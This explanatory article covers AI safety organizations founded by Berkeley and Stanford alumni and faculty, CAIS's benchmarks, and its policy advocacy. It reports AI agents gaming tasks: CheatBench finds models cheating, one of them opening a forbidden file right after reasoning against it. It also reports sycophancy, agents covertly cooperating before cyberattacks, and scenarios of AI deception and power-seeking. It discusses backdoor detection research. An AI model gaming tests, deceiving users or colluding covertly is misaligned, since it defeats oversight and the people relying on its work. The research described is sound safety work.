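# AI safety organizations founded by former Berkeley and Stanford students and faculty

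## Which safety organizations came out of Berkeley and Stanford?

Since about 2021, people who studied or taught at UC Berkeley or Stanford have founded several AI safety organizations. The main ones are the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), FAR.AI, Transluce and the MATS research program. All four are nonprofits, and no university owns any of them. They came out of a fairly small circle of a few doctoral advisers at Berkeley, one at Stanford, and a Stanford initiative that grew out of an undergraduate course on human extinction.

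AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, deliberate attack or the pursuit of something their makers never intended. Researchers define the field differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, divides it into four problems. Hendrycks and Steinhardt each later founded one of the four organizations. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* describes the problems as withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering machine-learning systems (alignment) and reducing the hazards of deployment (systemic safety). A robustness researcher might look for a doctored input that makes a model fail, while a monitoring researcher looks for signs that the failure is coming. Outsiders probably hear most about alignment, which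 the UK government's AI Security Institute describes as research on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

A spinout is an organization that a university's students, graduates or faculty set up to continue work, or a program, that began at the university. In business, the word often implies that the university holds shares or licenses a patent, but here it applies whether or not the university has a legal stake. Some of the work must have started on campus, so a founder's degree alone doesn't make an organization a spinout.

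### The academic groups

The best-known starting point at Berkeley is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research center of Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Much of CHAI's early research was about how a machine should behave when it is unsure what people want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers analyzed a simplified game in which a human wants to switch off a robot and the robot can disable the switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to let the human switch it off if it is uncertain how much the possible outcomes are worth. The intuition is that a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

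Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, did his doctorate under Russell (Singapore Conference on AI, *Adam Gleave*, 2025). He studied how to specify goals for systems that learn by trial and error, and how such systems fail. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, he demonstrated "adversarial policies", ways of playing against an AI opponent that make it fail even though the attacker's moves look almost random. Scott Emmons, another FAR.AI co-founder, was also Russell's doctoral student.

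Jacob Steinhardt runs a separate group at Berkeley, where he is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. He studies how to make models reliable when conditions change or an adversary interferes, and how people can supervise systems too large to inspect in detail. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor in the same engineering department, came to AI from computer security. Both advised Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*.

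Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists Hendrycks among its alumni, as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022. His advisers were CHAI affiliates, not core faculty, and the research he continued after leaving was closer to their work than to the core faculty's. He and one of those advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, worked together on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. The Singapore conference's profile credits MMLU to Hendrycks, while LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from another AI safety nonprofit, credits it to Steinhardt.

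CAIS also has an academic link to Stanford through Steinhardt, who advised Hendrycks at Berkeley, with Song as the second adviser. Steinhardt earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, as the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) notes, and then worked at OpenAI.

The other Stanford source was the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration between faculty and students that launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction", an undergraduate course taught by Professors Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. SERI was not a machine-learning group, and AI was one of several subjects it covered. In describing SERI's purpose, the Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* names threats including nuclear war, pandemics,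 bioterrorism and the extreme effects of climate change, but not AI, although SERI did run a reading group on AI safety.

Much of SERI's money came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It recommended $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, speakers and faculty support. The Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described such grants more critically, as part of an effort by wealthy technology philanthropists to recruit elite students to the fight against rogue AI, and said the money launched SERI. Open Philanthropy says Luby and Edwards would use the money to expand what they were already doing, and dates its earlier support to December 2019, five months before the launch. The two accounts are not far apart, since the professors created the course themselves but had Open Philanthropy's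 support before SERI launched.

Stanford also has a Center for AI Safety, which is part of the university and unrelated to the nonprofit CAIS despite the shared name. The center's *Our People* lists Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer as its directors.

### The organizations and their founders

The table lists the four main organizations and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an older support organization that is part of the history of several others.

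| Organization | Year | Founders | Tie to Berkeley or Stanford | Legal form | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | 2017 | Andrew Critch | Berkeley PhD in mathematics; research scientist at CHAI | Public charity | Hiring and administration for university research groups |
| CAIS | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Hendrycks: Berkeley PhD under Steinhardt and Song. Zhang: CAIS states none | Nonprofit | Research, field-building and advocacy |
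| FAR.AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons, Karl Berzins | Gleave and Emmons: Berkeley PhDs under Russell. Berzins: degrees from the University of New South Wales | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Research on AI safety and security; events |
| Transluce | 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Steinhardt: Berkeley associate professor, Stanford PhD under Liang. Schwettmann: MIT PhD | Nonprofit | Tools for examining how AI models work and behave |
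| MATS | 2021 as a program, 2024 as an independent body | Ryan Kidd, Christian Smith | Kidd: research for SERI, PhD from Queensland. Smith: studied at Stanford | Under BERI until 2024, now a 501(c)(3) | Mentored research training |

The code 501(c)(3) refers to the section of US tax law that exempts charities from income tax.

The Center for AI Safety's *About us* names Zhang as a co-founder without mentioning a university, so the case for calling CAIS a Berkeley spinout depends on Hendrycks's ties to Berkeley. The case is still strong because he directs both the organization and its research.

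FAR.AI's founding date and founders are less clear. *FAR.AI*, a profile on the jobs site Built In Seattle, gives the founding year as 2022, but Open Philanthropy dates its first support for the Fund for Alignment Research, as FAR.AI was first called, to October 2021. Its first four leaders were Gleave, Emmons, Ethan Perez and Claudia Shi, and only Gleave and Emmons came from Berkeley. In an early grant, Open Philanthropy described the fund as "led by Ethan Perez", who planned to hire and supervise four engineers. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, the institute's staff page, lists Shi as a doctoral candidate at Columbia University and names Gleave and Berzins as the co-founders. Before FAR.AI, Berzins was head of strategy at an Australian robotics and navigation company, according to FAR.AI's profile *Karl Berzins*. Emmons has since moved to Google DeepMind, but FAR.AI still credits him as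 a co-founder in *Scott Emmons*.

Transluce is a simpler mixed case, with ties to both Berkeley and MIT. Schwettmann earned her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and worked there as a research scientist, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. On founders alone, MIT has as good a claim to Transluce as Berkeley does. Berkeley's claim is stronger overall because Steinhardt, the chief executive, still has a research group there on closely related questions.

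BERI fits the definition of a spinout only loosely. Critch wrote his doctoral thesis on algebraic statistics under the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels, and he started BERI the year he joined CHAI. BERI exists to help groups that stay inside universities and has no research agenda of its own. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Virtue AI, a company, also have founders with Berkeley ties, but they too are spinouts only in a loose sense.

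### Three routes out of the university

Hendrycks built CAIS and Gleave built FAR.AI as they were finishing their doctorates, rather than taking an academic post or a job in industry, as new PhDs usually do. Gleave's *Adam Gleave* gives 2022 as the year of his doctorate, while CHAI lists him as a student until 2023. By either date, Open Philanthropy was already funding the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR.AI) while he was a student. The university has no further say in the work of a founder who leaves, but the founder keeps former advisers and fellow students as contacts. CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, now advises FAR.AI.

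Steinhardt founded Transluce while on the Berkeley faculty and has kept his post. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as both associate professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, and according to LawZero's biography, he runs his Berkeley research group alongside the new lab. He should therefore not be counted among the people Berkeley has lost, though Transluce takes time he could otherwise spend there. Hendrycks did leave Berkeley, but he was a student whose time there was due to end anyway.

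MATS began as the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, a two-month program in which students worked on alignment problems under a mentor. Even at the start, its connection to the university was weaker than the name implied. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records that the first grants for the program, and the funding for its second cohort, went to BERI for a collaboration with SERI. When Open Philanthropy made a later grant, following support in June 2023, it described the program as a collaboration between BERI and another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, and no longer mentioned SERI.

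Until 2024 BERI was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes in donations and carries the legal responsibility for a project with no charitable status of its own. MATS then incorporated separately. Its founders had never been Stanford faculty. According to MATS, Kidd had done alignment research for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) after a physics doctorate in Australia, and Smith had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford. SERI, which had started MATS, remained at Stanford after MATS left, and the menu of its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* includes a symposium for 2026.

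### Berkeley the university and Berkeley the city

Many AI safety organizations have worked in the city of Berkeley, and people in the field often say "Berkeley" to mean the local community rather than the campus. Open Philanthropy, for example, wrote that MATS would connect its scholars with "the Berkeley alignment research community". Three well-known organizations have worked in the city but did not grow out of a UC Berkeley research group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does theoretical work on advanced AI, Redwood Research does experimental safety research, and METR measures what AI models can do.

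MIRI, Redwood and METR have people in common with Berkeley. Critch was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before he joined CHAI. Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student of Russell and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan, worked at Redwood and then at METR, and sits on FAR.AI's board. Gleave is on the board of METR, which listed him as an adviser and board member in *Adam Gleave* when it was called ARC Evals. These ties help explain how ideas and job offers travel around the Bay Area, but a shared board member does not make METR a spinout of Russell's center.

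A safety organization's location does not reliably indicate its university origins. Owain Evans leads a safety group in Berkeley and is an affiliate of CHAI, but his doctorate is from MIT and he did his earlier alignment work at Oxford. CAIS, whose founder trained at Berkeley, is based in San Francisco, according to The Org's *Center for AI Safety*. MATS, which began under a Stanford name, has its American office in Berkeley, according to Kidd's *About*.

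## How did doctoral benchmark research at Berkeley become the Center for AI Safety's research program?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does much of its technical research by building benchmarks, as Dan Hendrycks did when he was a student. He picks a mistake that AI models might make, assembles a large set of tasks that would reveal it, sets a scoring rule that leaves little to human judgment, and publishes the benchmark so that other groups can try to improve the score. His student work used distorted photographs, exam questions and moral dilemmas, while CAIS has used questions about biosecurity, professional assignments, and tasks with the answer key left where an AI agent can find it.

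### The early benchmarks

Hendrycks began this work two years before starting his doctorate, when he and Kevin Gimpel released *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They addressed the problem that a classifier has to choose among the categories it was trained on. If those are only cats and dogs, it will label an X-ray as one or the other.

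A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the raw score for category k is z_k, the probability is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j. The exponential exaggerates small differences between scores, so the top probability can be high even when the input is nonsense. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so their detector flags an input when its top probability is too low.

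They also set standard tasks and metrics for the problem and said they hoped future research would beat their baseline. Less than a year later, ODIN, a method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a setting that still accepted 95% of familiar images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to surpass. The second claim is generous, since ODIN had already surpassed the baseline by a wide margin, but the rush to improve on it shows how a simple public target can spur research on a topic.

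Hendrycks was at Berkeley by the time of his next major benchmark, ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it to test image classifiers on pictures degraded in ordinary ways, such as by blur or noise. Most robustness researchers at the time were instead studying the worst distortion an attacker could devise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet, an early deep network, and the later ResNet designs. The newer networks were more accurate overall, but degraded pictures reduced their accuracy by about as much.

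Gimpel and Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, co-wrote those two papers with Hendrycks, but his doctoral advisers, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, did not. On that evidence, Hendrycks did not learn to build benchmarks from his Berkeley advisers, although he did his best-known student work with them. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which tests whether language models can predict common moral judgments about short written scenarios. The test covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Song and Steinhardt were co-authors, as was Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The group described models of the time as having a promising but incomplete ability to predict these judgments, and hoped that this ability might one day help people steer chatbots.

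MATH, another of the student benchmarks, has no obvious connection to safety. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. A model writes its final answer, such as 2/3, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct one.

### MMLU as a worked example

MMLU is the most influential of these tests and a clear example of the method. Models had reached superhuman scores on an earlier language benchmark, GLUE, within a year of its release in 2018, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted about as long. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests missed most of what models had learned from Wikipedia, thousands of books and much of the web. Many of the tests covered common sense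 that nearly every child has, and the group wanted to test subjects that people have to study.

Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. To answer one law question, a model must determine whether an encyclopedia salesman who ignored a no-trespassing sign can recover damages for injuries from explosives buried in the driveway.

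The researchers give the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and a new question with four options, followed by the word "Answer". They count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so no human grader is needed. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

Random guessing earns 25%, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8%. Where they could, they used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam, which is around 87% for medical licensing. Where that score wasn't available, they made an educated guess.

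The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about the same as random guessing. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, reached 43.9%, while UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, reached 48.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It could reproduce the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. In some subjects, its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

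The argument for treating MMLU as safety research rests partly on GPT-3's scores on questions about law and morality, which were close to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues found this particularly worrying because future models will need to know what is legal and what is ethical. But most of the 57 subjects test general knowledge, and AI developers adopted MMLU as a general measure of how good their models were. The strongest models now score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

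Hendrycks and Steinhardt can both claim credit for MMLU. The paper has seven authors, with Hendrycks first and Song and Steinhardt last, where advisers usually appear. Four of the seven were at Berkeley, and the others were at Columbia, Chicago and Illinois. Two of those three, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, later worked with Hendrycks at CAIS, so part of the team moved to the organization along with the method.

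### From benchmarks to a research agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is the link between the student work and CAIS. In this 2021 paper, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two researchers from Google and OpenAI divide the field into four problem areas. For each problem, they give a motivation and a set of "directions", which are mostly things for machine-learning researchers to build and measure.

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model during training. It could, for instance, make a face-recognition lock open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers plant hidden functions in models and check whether their detection methods find them. For dangerous abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, they propose a constantly updated set of screening tests, along with ways to make a model forget what it has learned.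 Even for their most philosophical problem, building AI that can reason about values, they suggest a measurable first goal, a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad.

The paper also placed Hendrycks's earlier work in the field he was helping to define. It cites ImageNet-C among existing robustness tests, the 2016 baseline under monitoring, and ETHICS under alignment, where it also cites MMLU as the reference for teaching models the law. He had not presented all of these as parts of one safety program when he made them.

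An appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" rates each problem by how important, neglected and tractable it is. Adversarial robustness gets the lowest rating for neglect because it was already among the most researched topics at leading conferences. The proposed strategy includes training people to put safety measures into practice and building a research community. The paper concludes that, whichever problems turn out to matter most, success depends on "having a large and capable research community." At the time, Hendrycks had a federal graduate fellowship and an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which could fund his own research but not a community. CAIS, which he co-founded the next year, combined research with field-building and later took up advocacy as well.

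### The same method at CAIS

CAIS's benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), closely follows the 2021 agenda in *Unsolved Problems*, which called for both screening tests and ways to make models forget chosen knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) returned to the multiple-choice format of MMLU, with questions that experts selected on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that answers them well may know things that would help an attacker, so a low score is the goal. The benchmark comes with collections of papers and documents for "unlearning", the removal of chosen knowledge from a model after training.

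A low score on the biology and cybersecurity questions proves little on its own, because a model that had lost its knowledge generally would also score low. Researchers therefore use MMLU, which no longer separates the best models, to check whether a model has kept the knowledge it was supposed to keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares two unlearning methods on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. The newer method left both models with lower accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions than the older one did, and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. Multiple-choice scores cannot settle a concern that Hendrycks and colleagues raised in 2021, that a capability may look absent when it is only hidden or partly removed.

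CAIS then worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, on two broader benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a harder successor to academic tests like MMLU. Students had compiled MMLU from existing questions, but the new exam drew on a large pool of outside contributors and lists well over a hundred authors. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses professional assignments instead of exam questions to measure how much remote work AI can automate. Mazeika was joint first author, and Basart and Hendrycks were also on the team. The three had worked together on MMLU five years earlier.

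In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) turned to how models behave under pressure to succeed. The 29 September issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* announced CheatBench, CAIS's own benchmark of models' tendency to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists CAIS as the affiliation of all three lead authors and of Hendrycks, the last author.

CheatBench tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each test has an assignment that calls for honest work, a clue that points to a way of cheating, and a precise definition of what counts as cheating. In one test, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The overall score is the unweighted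 average of ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design and chess. Nine categories count attempts to cheat, and the tenth, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its estimate of a probability toward what the user seems to want.

Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at about 47%. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories but tried to cheat in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, which account for more than half of its total. In one recorded case, the earlier Claude Opus 5 failed seven times to design an acceptable protein, produced reasoning that it should not look at a colleague's designs, and then opened the file containing them in its next command.

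The rates also depend on the test setup. Phan and colleagues reran six of the models with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a computer, and the average for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In the chess test, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. A CheatBench score therefore reflects the software and instructions as well as the model. The researchers also warn that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

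Besides benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) home page lists training methods, such as one for reducing political manipulation by models, and essays on ethics and strategy. But benchmarks are the clearest link between Hendrycks's time at Berkeley and CAIS's technical work.

### Do these benchmarks measure safety?

Several of these benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, *Humanity's Last Exam* and the Remote Labor Index, measure how much a model knows and how well it reasons. The surest way for a company to raise its score on any of these four is to build a more powerful model, and a public ranking gives it another reason to do so. It is fair to ask why an organization that worries about powerful AI keeps producing such rankings.

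Researchers at CAIS have taken up part of this objection. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) accept that a benchmark works as an implicit competition among developers, and add that it also provides information about what models can do, which can guide policy. Safetywashing means presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety, and they test how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

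They first collected many language models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC1, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. Model i's capability score is the i-th entry of B · PC1. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks.

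The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings matched. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A result near 100% means the more capable models almost always look safer, and a negative result means they tend to look less safe. For comparison, SAT and ACT math scores have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

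| Benchmark or measure | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizing natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Predicting common moral judgments | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
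| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text that tricks a model into harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For ImageNet-A and the calibration measure, the comparison is with plain accuracy on ImageNet and MMLU rather than with the combined capability score.

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability. Two that Hendrycks worked on at Berkeley, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, are among those that track it most closely. ImageNet-A measures almost the same thing as ordinary image recognition tests, and a developer could get a higher ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, so the result fits a remark in *Unsolved Problems* that sociopaths can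 be intelligent and aware of morality without acting morally. The study's results were very different for tests of how models tend to behave, such as the one for sycophancy.

WMDP is harder to interpret. Its correlation with capability is negative because the scores are inverted, so that lower accuracy counts as better. Without the inversion, scores on its biosecurity questions would track capability about as closely as ETHICS scores do. WMDP is still usable as a safety benchmark because developers cannot improve their results by making a model more capable. A more capable model usually knows more about dangerous subjects, so developers have to suppress that knowledge deliberately.

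How closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy can depend on its formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among the chat models because it adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score without becoming better at judging its own uncertainty. When the researchers used only the square root of the calibration term, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

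The study is a serious answer to one part of the objection. It gives a practical way to tell whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond general capability, and CAIS published it even though it counted against some of Hendrycks's best-known work. Its correlations between models' scores cannot show whether benchmarks speed up AI development, which would require evidence of how companies changed their research after a benchmark appeared. The study also came out before *Humanity's Last Exam* and the Remote Labor Index. Both are designed so that a better score means a more capable model, so their justification has to be that governments and the public benefit from knowing what AI can do, and that this benefit outweighs whatever push the rankings give to developers.

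CheatBench comes closer to what *Safetywashing* recommends, because it measures behavior and because more capable models still cheat. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones. This was partly because they were worse at finding the planted clues, but they also cheated less often after finding one. In the creative writing tasks, however, GPT-5 cheated 95% of the time and GPT-6 Astra only 35%. Other evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The first recommendation in *Safetywashing* was that every new safety evaluation should report its correlation with capability. The main text of *CheatBench*, which shares four authors with the earlier study, does not report this correlation.

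## How did the Center for AI Safety move into advocacy and policy?

CAIS began public advocacy about a year after its founding, and its campaigns have become more specific over time. In 2023 it asked prominent people to sign a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. In 2024 it helped write a California bill. In 2025 Hendrycks co-wrote a strategy for rival states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. In November 2026 CAIS led a public campaign against a single company, Anthropic.

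### The extinction statement

Hendrycks founded CAIS in 2022 with Oliver Zhang, who also helped start MATS. It was still small in 2023, when a TIME profile of Hendrycks reported that it had more than a dozen employees. Scharfenberg wrote in the Boston Globe article *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* that serious funding had arrived only in the previous few months.

By then Hendrycks was also writing about how AI could cause a catastrophe. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that ordinary business competition pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. In its scenario, some companies also loosen the limits on those systems, for example by replacing an instruction not to break the law with one not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the less restricted systems to usually win, so that deception and power-seeking spread even if nobody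 wants them to.

He, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside applied similar reasoning to armies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Military leaders who fear falling behind give AI systems control of more weapons, and a system that wrongly detects an attack could then start a war by retaliating.

If competition is the main danger, better safety methods alone cannot remove it. A company that adopts a costly method may lose to one that doesn't, so someone has to impose rules on all the competitors at once. Hendrycks told TIME that he hoped governments or international institutions would do this.

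In May 2023 CAIS published a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Hendrycks persuaded Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to sign, according to Scharfenberg. More than 500 academics and industry leaders had signed when TIME published its profile.

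The wording probably helped. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and none of those three executives signed it. The CAIS sentence named no law, deadline or company, so executives could sign it without having to change anything. The signatures were still useful to CAIS because many technology and policy experts dismissed talk of an AI catastrophe as science fiction, and now the heads of the leading companies had publicly taken it seriously.

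Hendrycks's forecasts at the time went much further than the statement. He told Scharfenberg it seemed plausible that AI would be able to build a bioweapon and to hack within a year, and that within two years it could have so much runaway power that people couldn't pull it back. Those two years ended in mid-2025 without any such loss of control. His forecast about hacking was closer, but too early. In August 2026, the lead story in an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was about OpenAI agents that had cooperated covertly before carrying out cyberattacks.

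### Money and a second organization

CAIS had $6.66 million in revenue in 2022, according to Cause IQ, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists revenue of $10.2 million and assets of $12.6 million, based on the 2024 filing.

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another compilation of filings, lists $13.0 million in grants from nine funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, which funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, gave $9.2 million, or about 70%. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million and Georgetown University about $361,000. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 in 2024, a small share but notable because the center campaigns for rules on OpenAI.

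FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, also funded CAIS. In October 2023 its bankruptcy lawyers told a court that FTX had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and asked for records of the money. CAIS's accounts are consistent with that figure. Grantable dates both Good Ventures grants to 2023, so a gift of about that size would account for nearly all of CAIS's 2022 revenue of $6.66 million. But charities can record a promised grant in a year before the funder pays it, so some of the 2022 revenue could instead have come from Good Ventures. The lawyers' request did not establish that CAIS had to return any money.

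In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, CAIS's leaders formed a separate lobbying organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) charity, and US tax law allows such charities to lobby only as an insubstantial part of their work. A charity can instead choose a limit based on what it spends on its mission. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 and a smaller percentage of spending above that, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $10 million a year on its mission may spend $650,000 of it on lobbying.

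The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a tax category with no such limit as long as the lobbying serves the organization's social purpose. But gifts to it are not tax-deductible. Private foundations such as Good Ventures may not earmark grants for lobbying, so lobbying money usually has to come from elsewhere.

The Action Fund started small. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists two employees for 2023, revenue of $718,870 and spending of $139,139, including $80,208 to pay its director, Varun Krovi. The Action Fund is legally separate from CAIS, but the same people were running both. Hendrycks was the Action Fund's unpaid president, and Bri Treece, CAIS's chief operating officer, was its unpaid secretary.

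### California's SB 1047

The Action Fund's largest known project was SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The fund co-sponsored the bill. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that formally back a bill and usually work on its text with the legislator. Hendrycks helped craft SB 1047, according to Observer (2025).

The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued companies whose models caused "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

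The bill took up two of CAIS's research interests. The first was the risk of biological weapons and cyberattacks, the main subjects of CAIS's WMDP benchmark, which came out a month after Wiener introduced the bill. The second was testing whether a model is dangerous. CAIS builds such tests, and the bill's required safety plan depends on them. But a computing threshold is a crude substitute for those tests, since it measures how much computing went into a model, which is a weak guide to what the model can do.

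Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar criticism when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

Hendrycks blamed the failure of SB 1047 on pressure from Silicon Valley and described the fight to Observer as public safety against corporate power. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, but so had some academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who warned that it would hurt university research and open-source software. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept a milder version of SB 1047's requirement for safety plans. It makes large developers publish their plans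 and report serious incidents.

### Deterring a race between states

As early as 2023, Hendrycks told TIME that corporate labs were "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a greater danger, a coming arms race between militaries. He predicted that without strong international coordination, such a race would have an 80% chance of killing all or most of humanity.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is an attempt to prevent that race. They define superintelligence as AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name they modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

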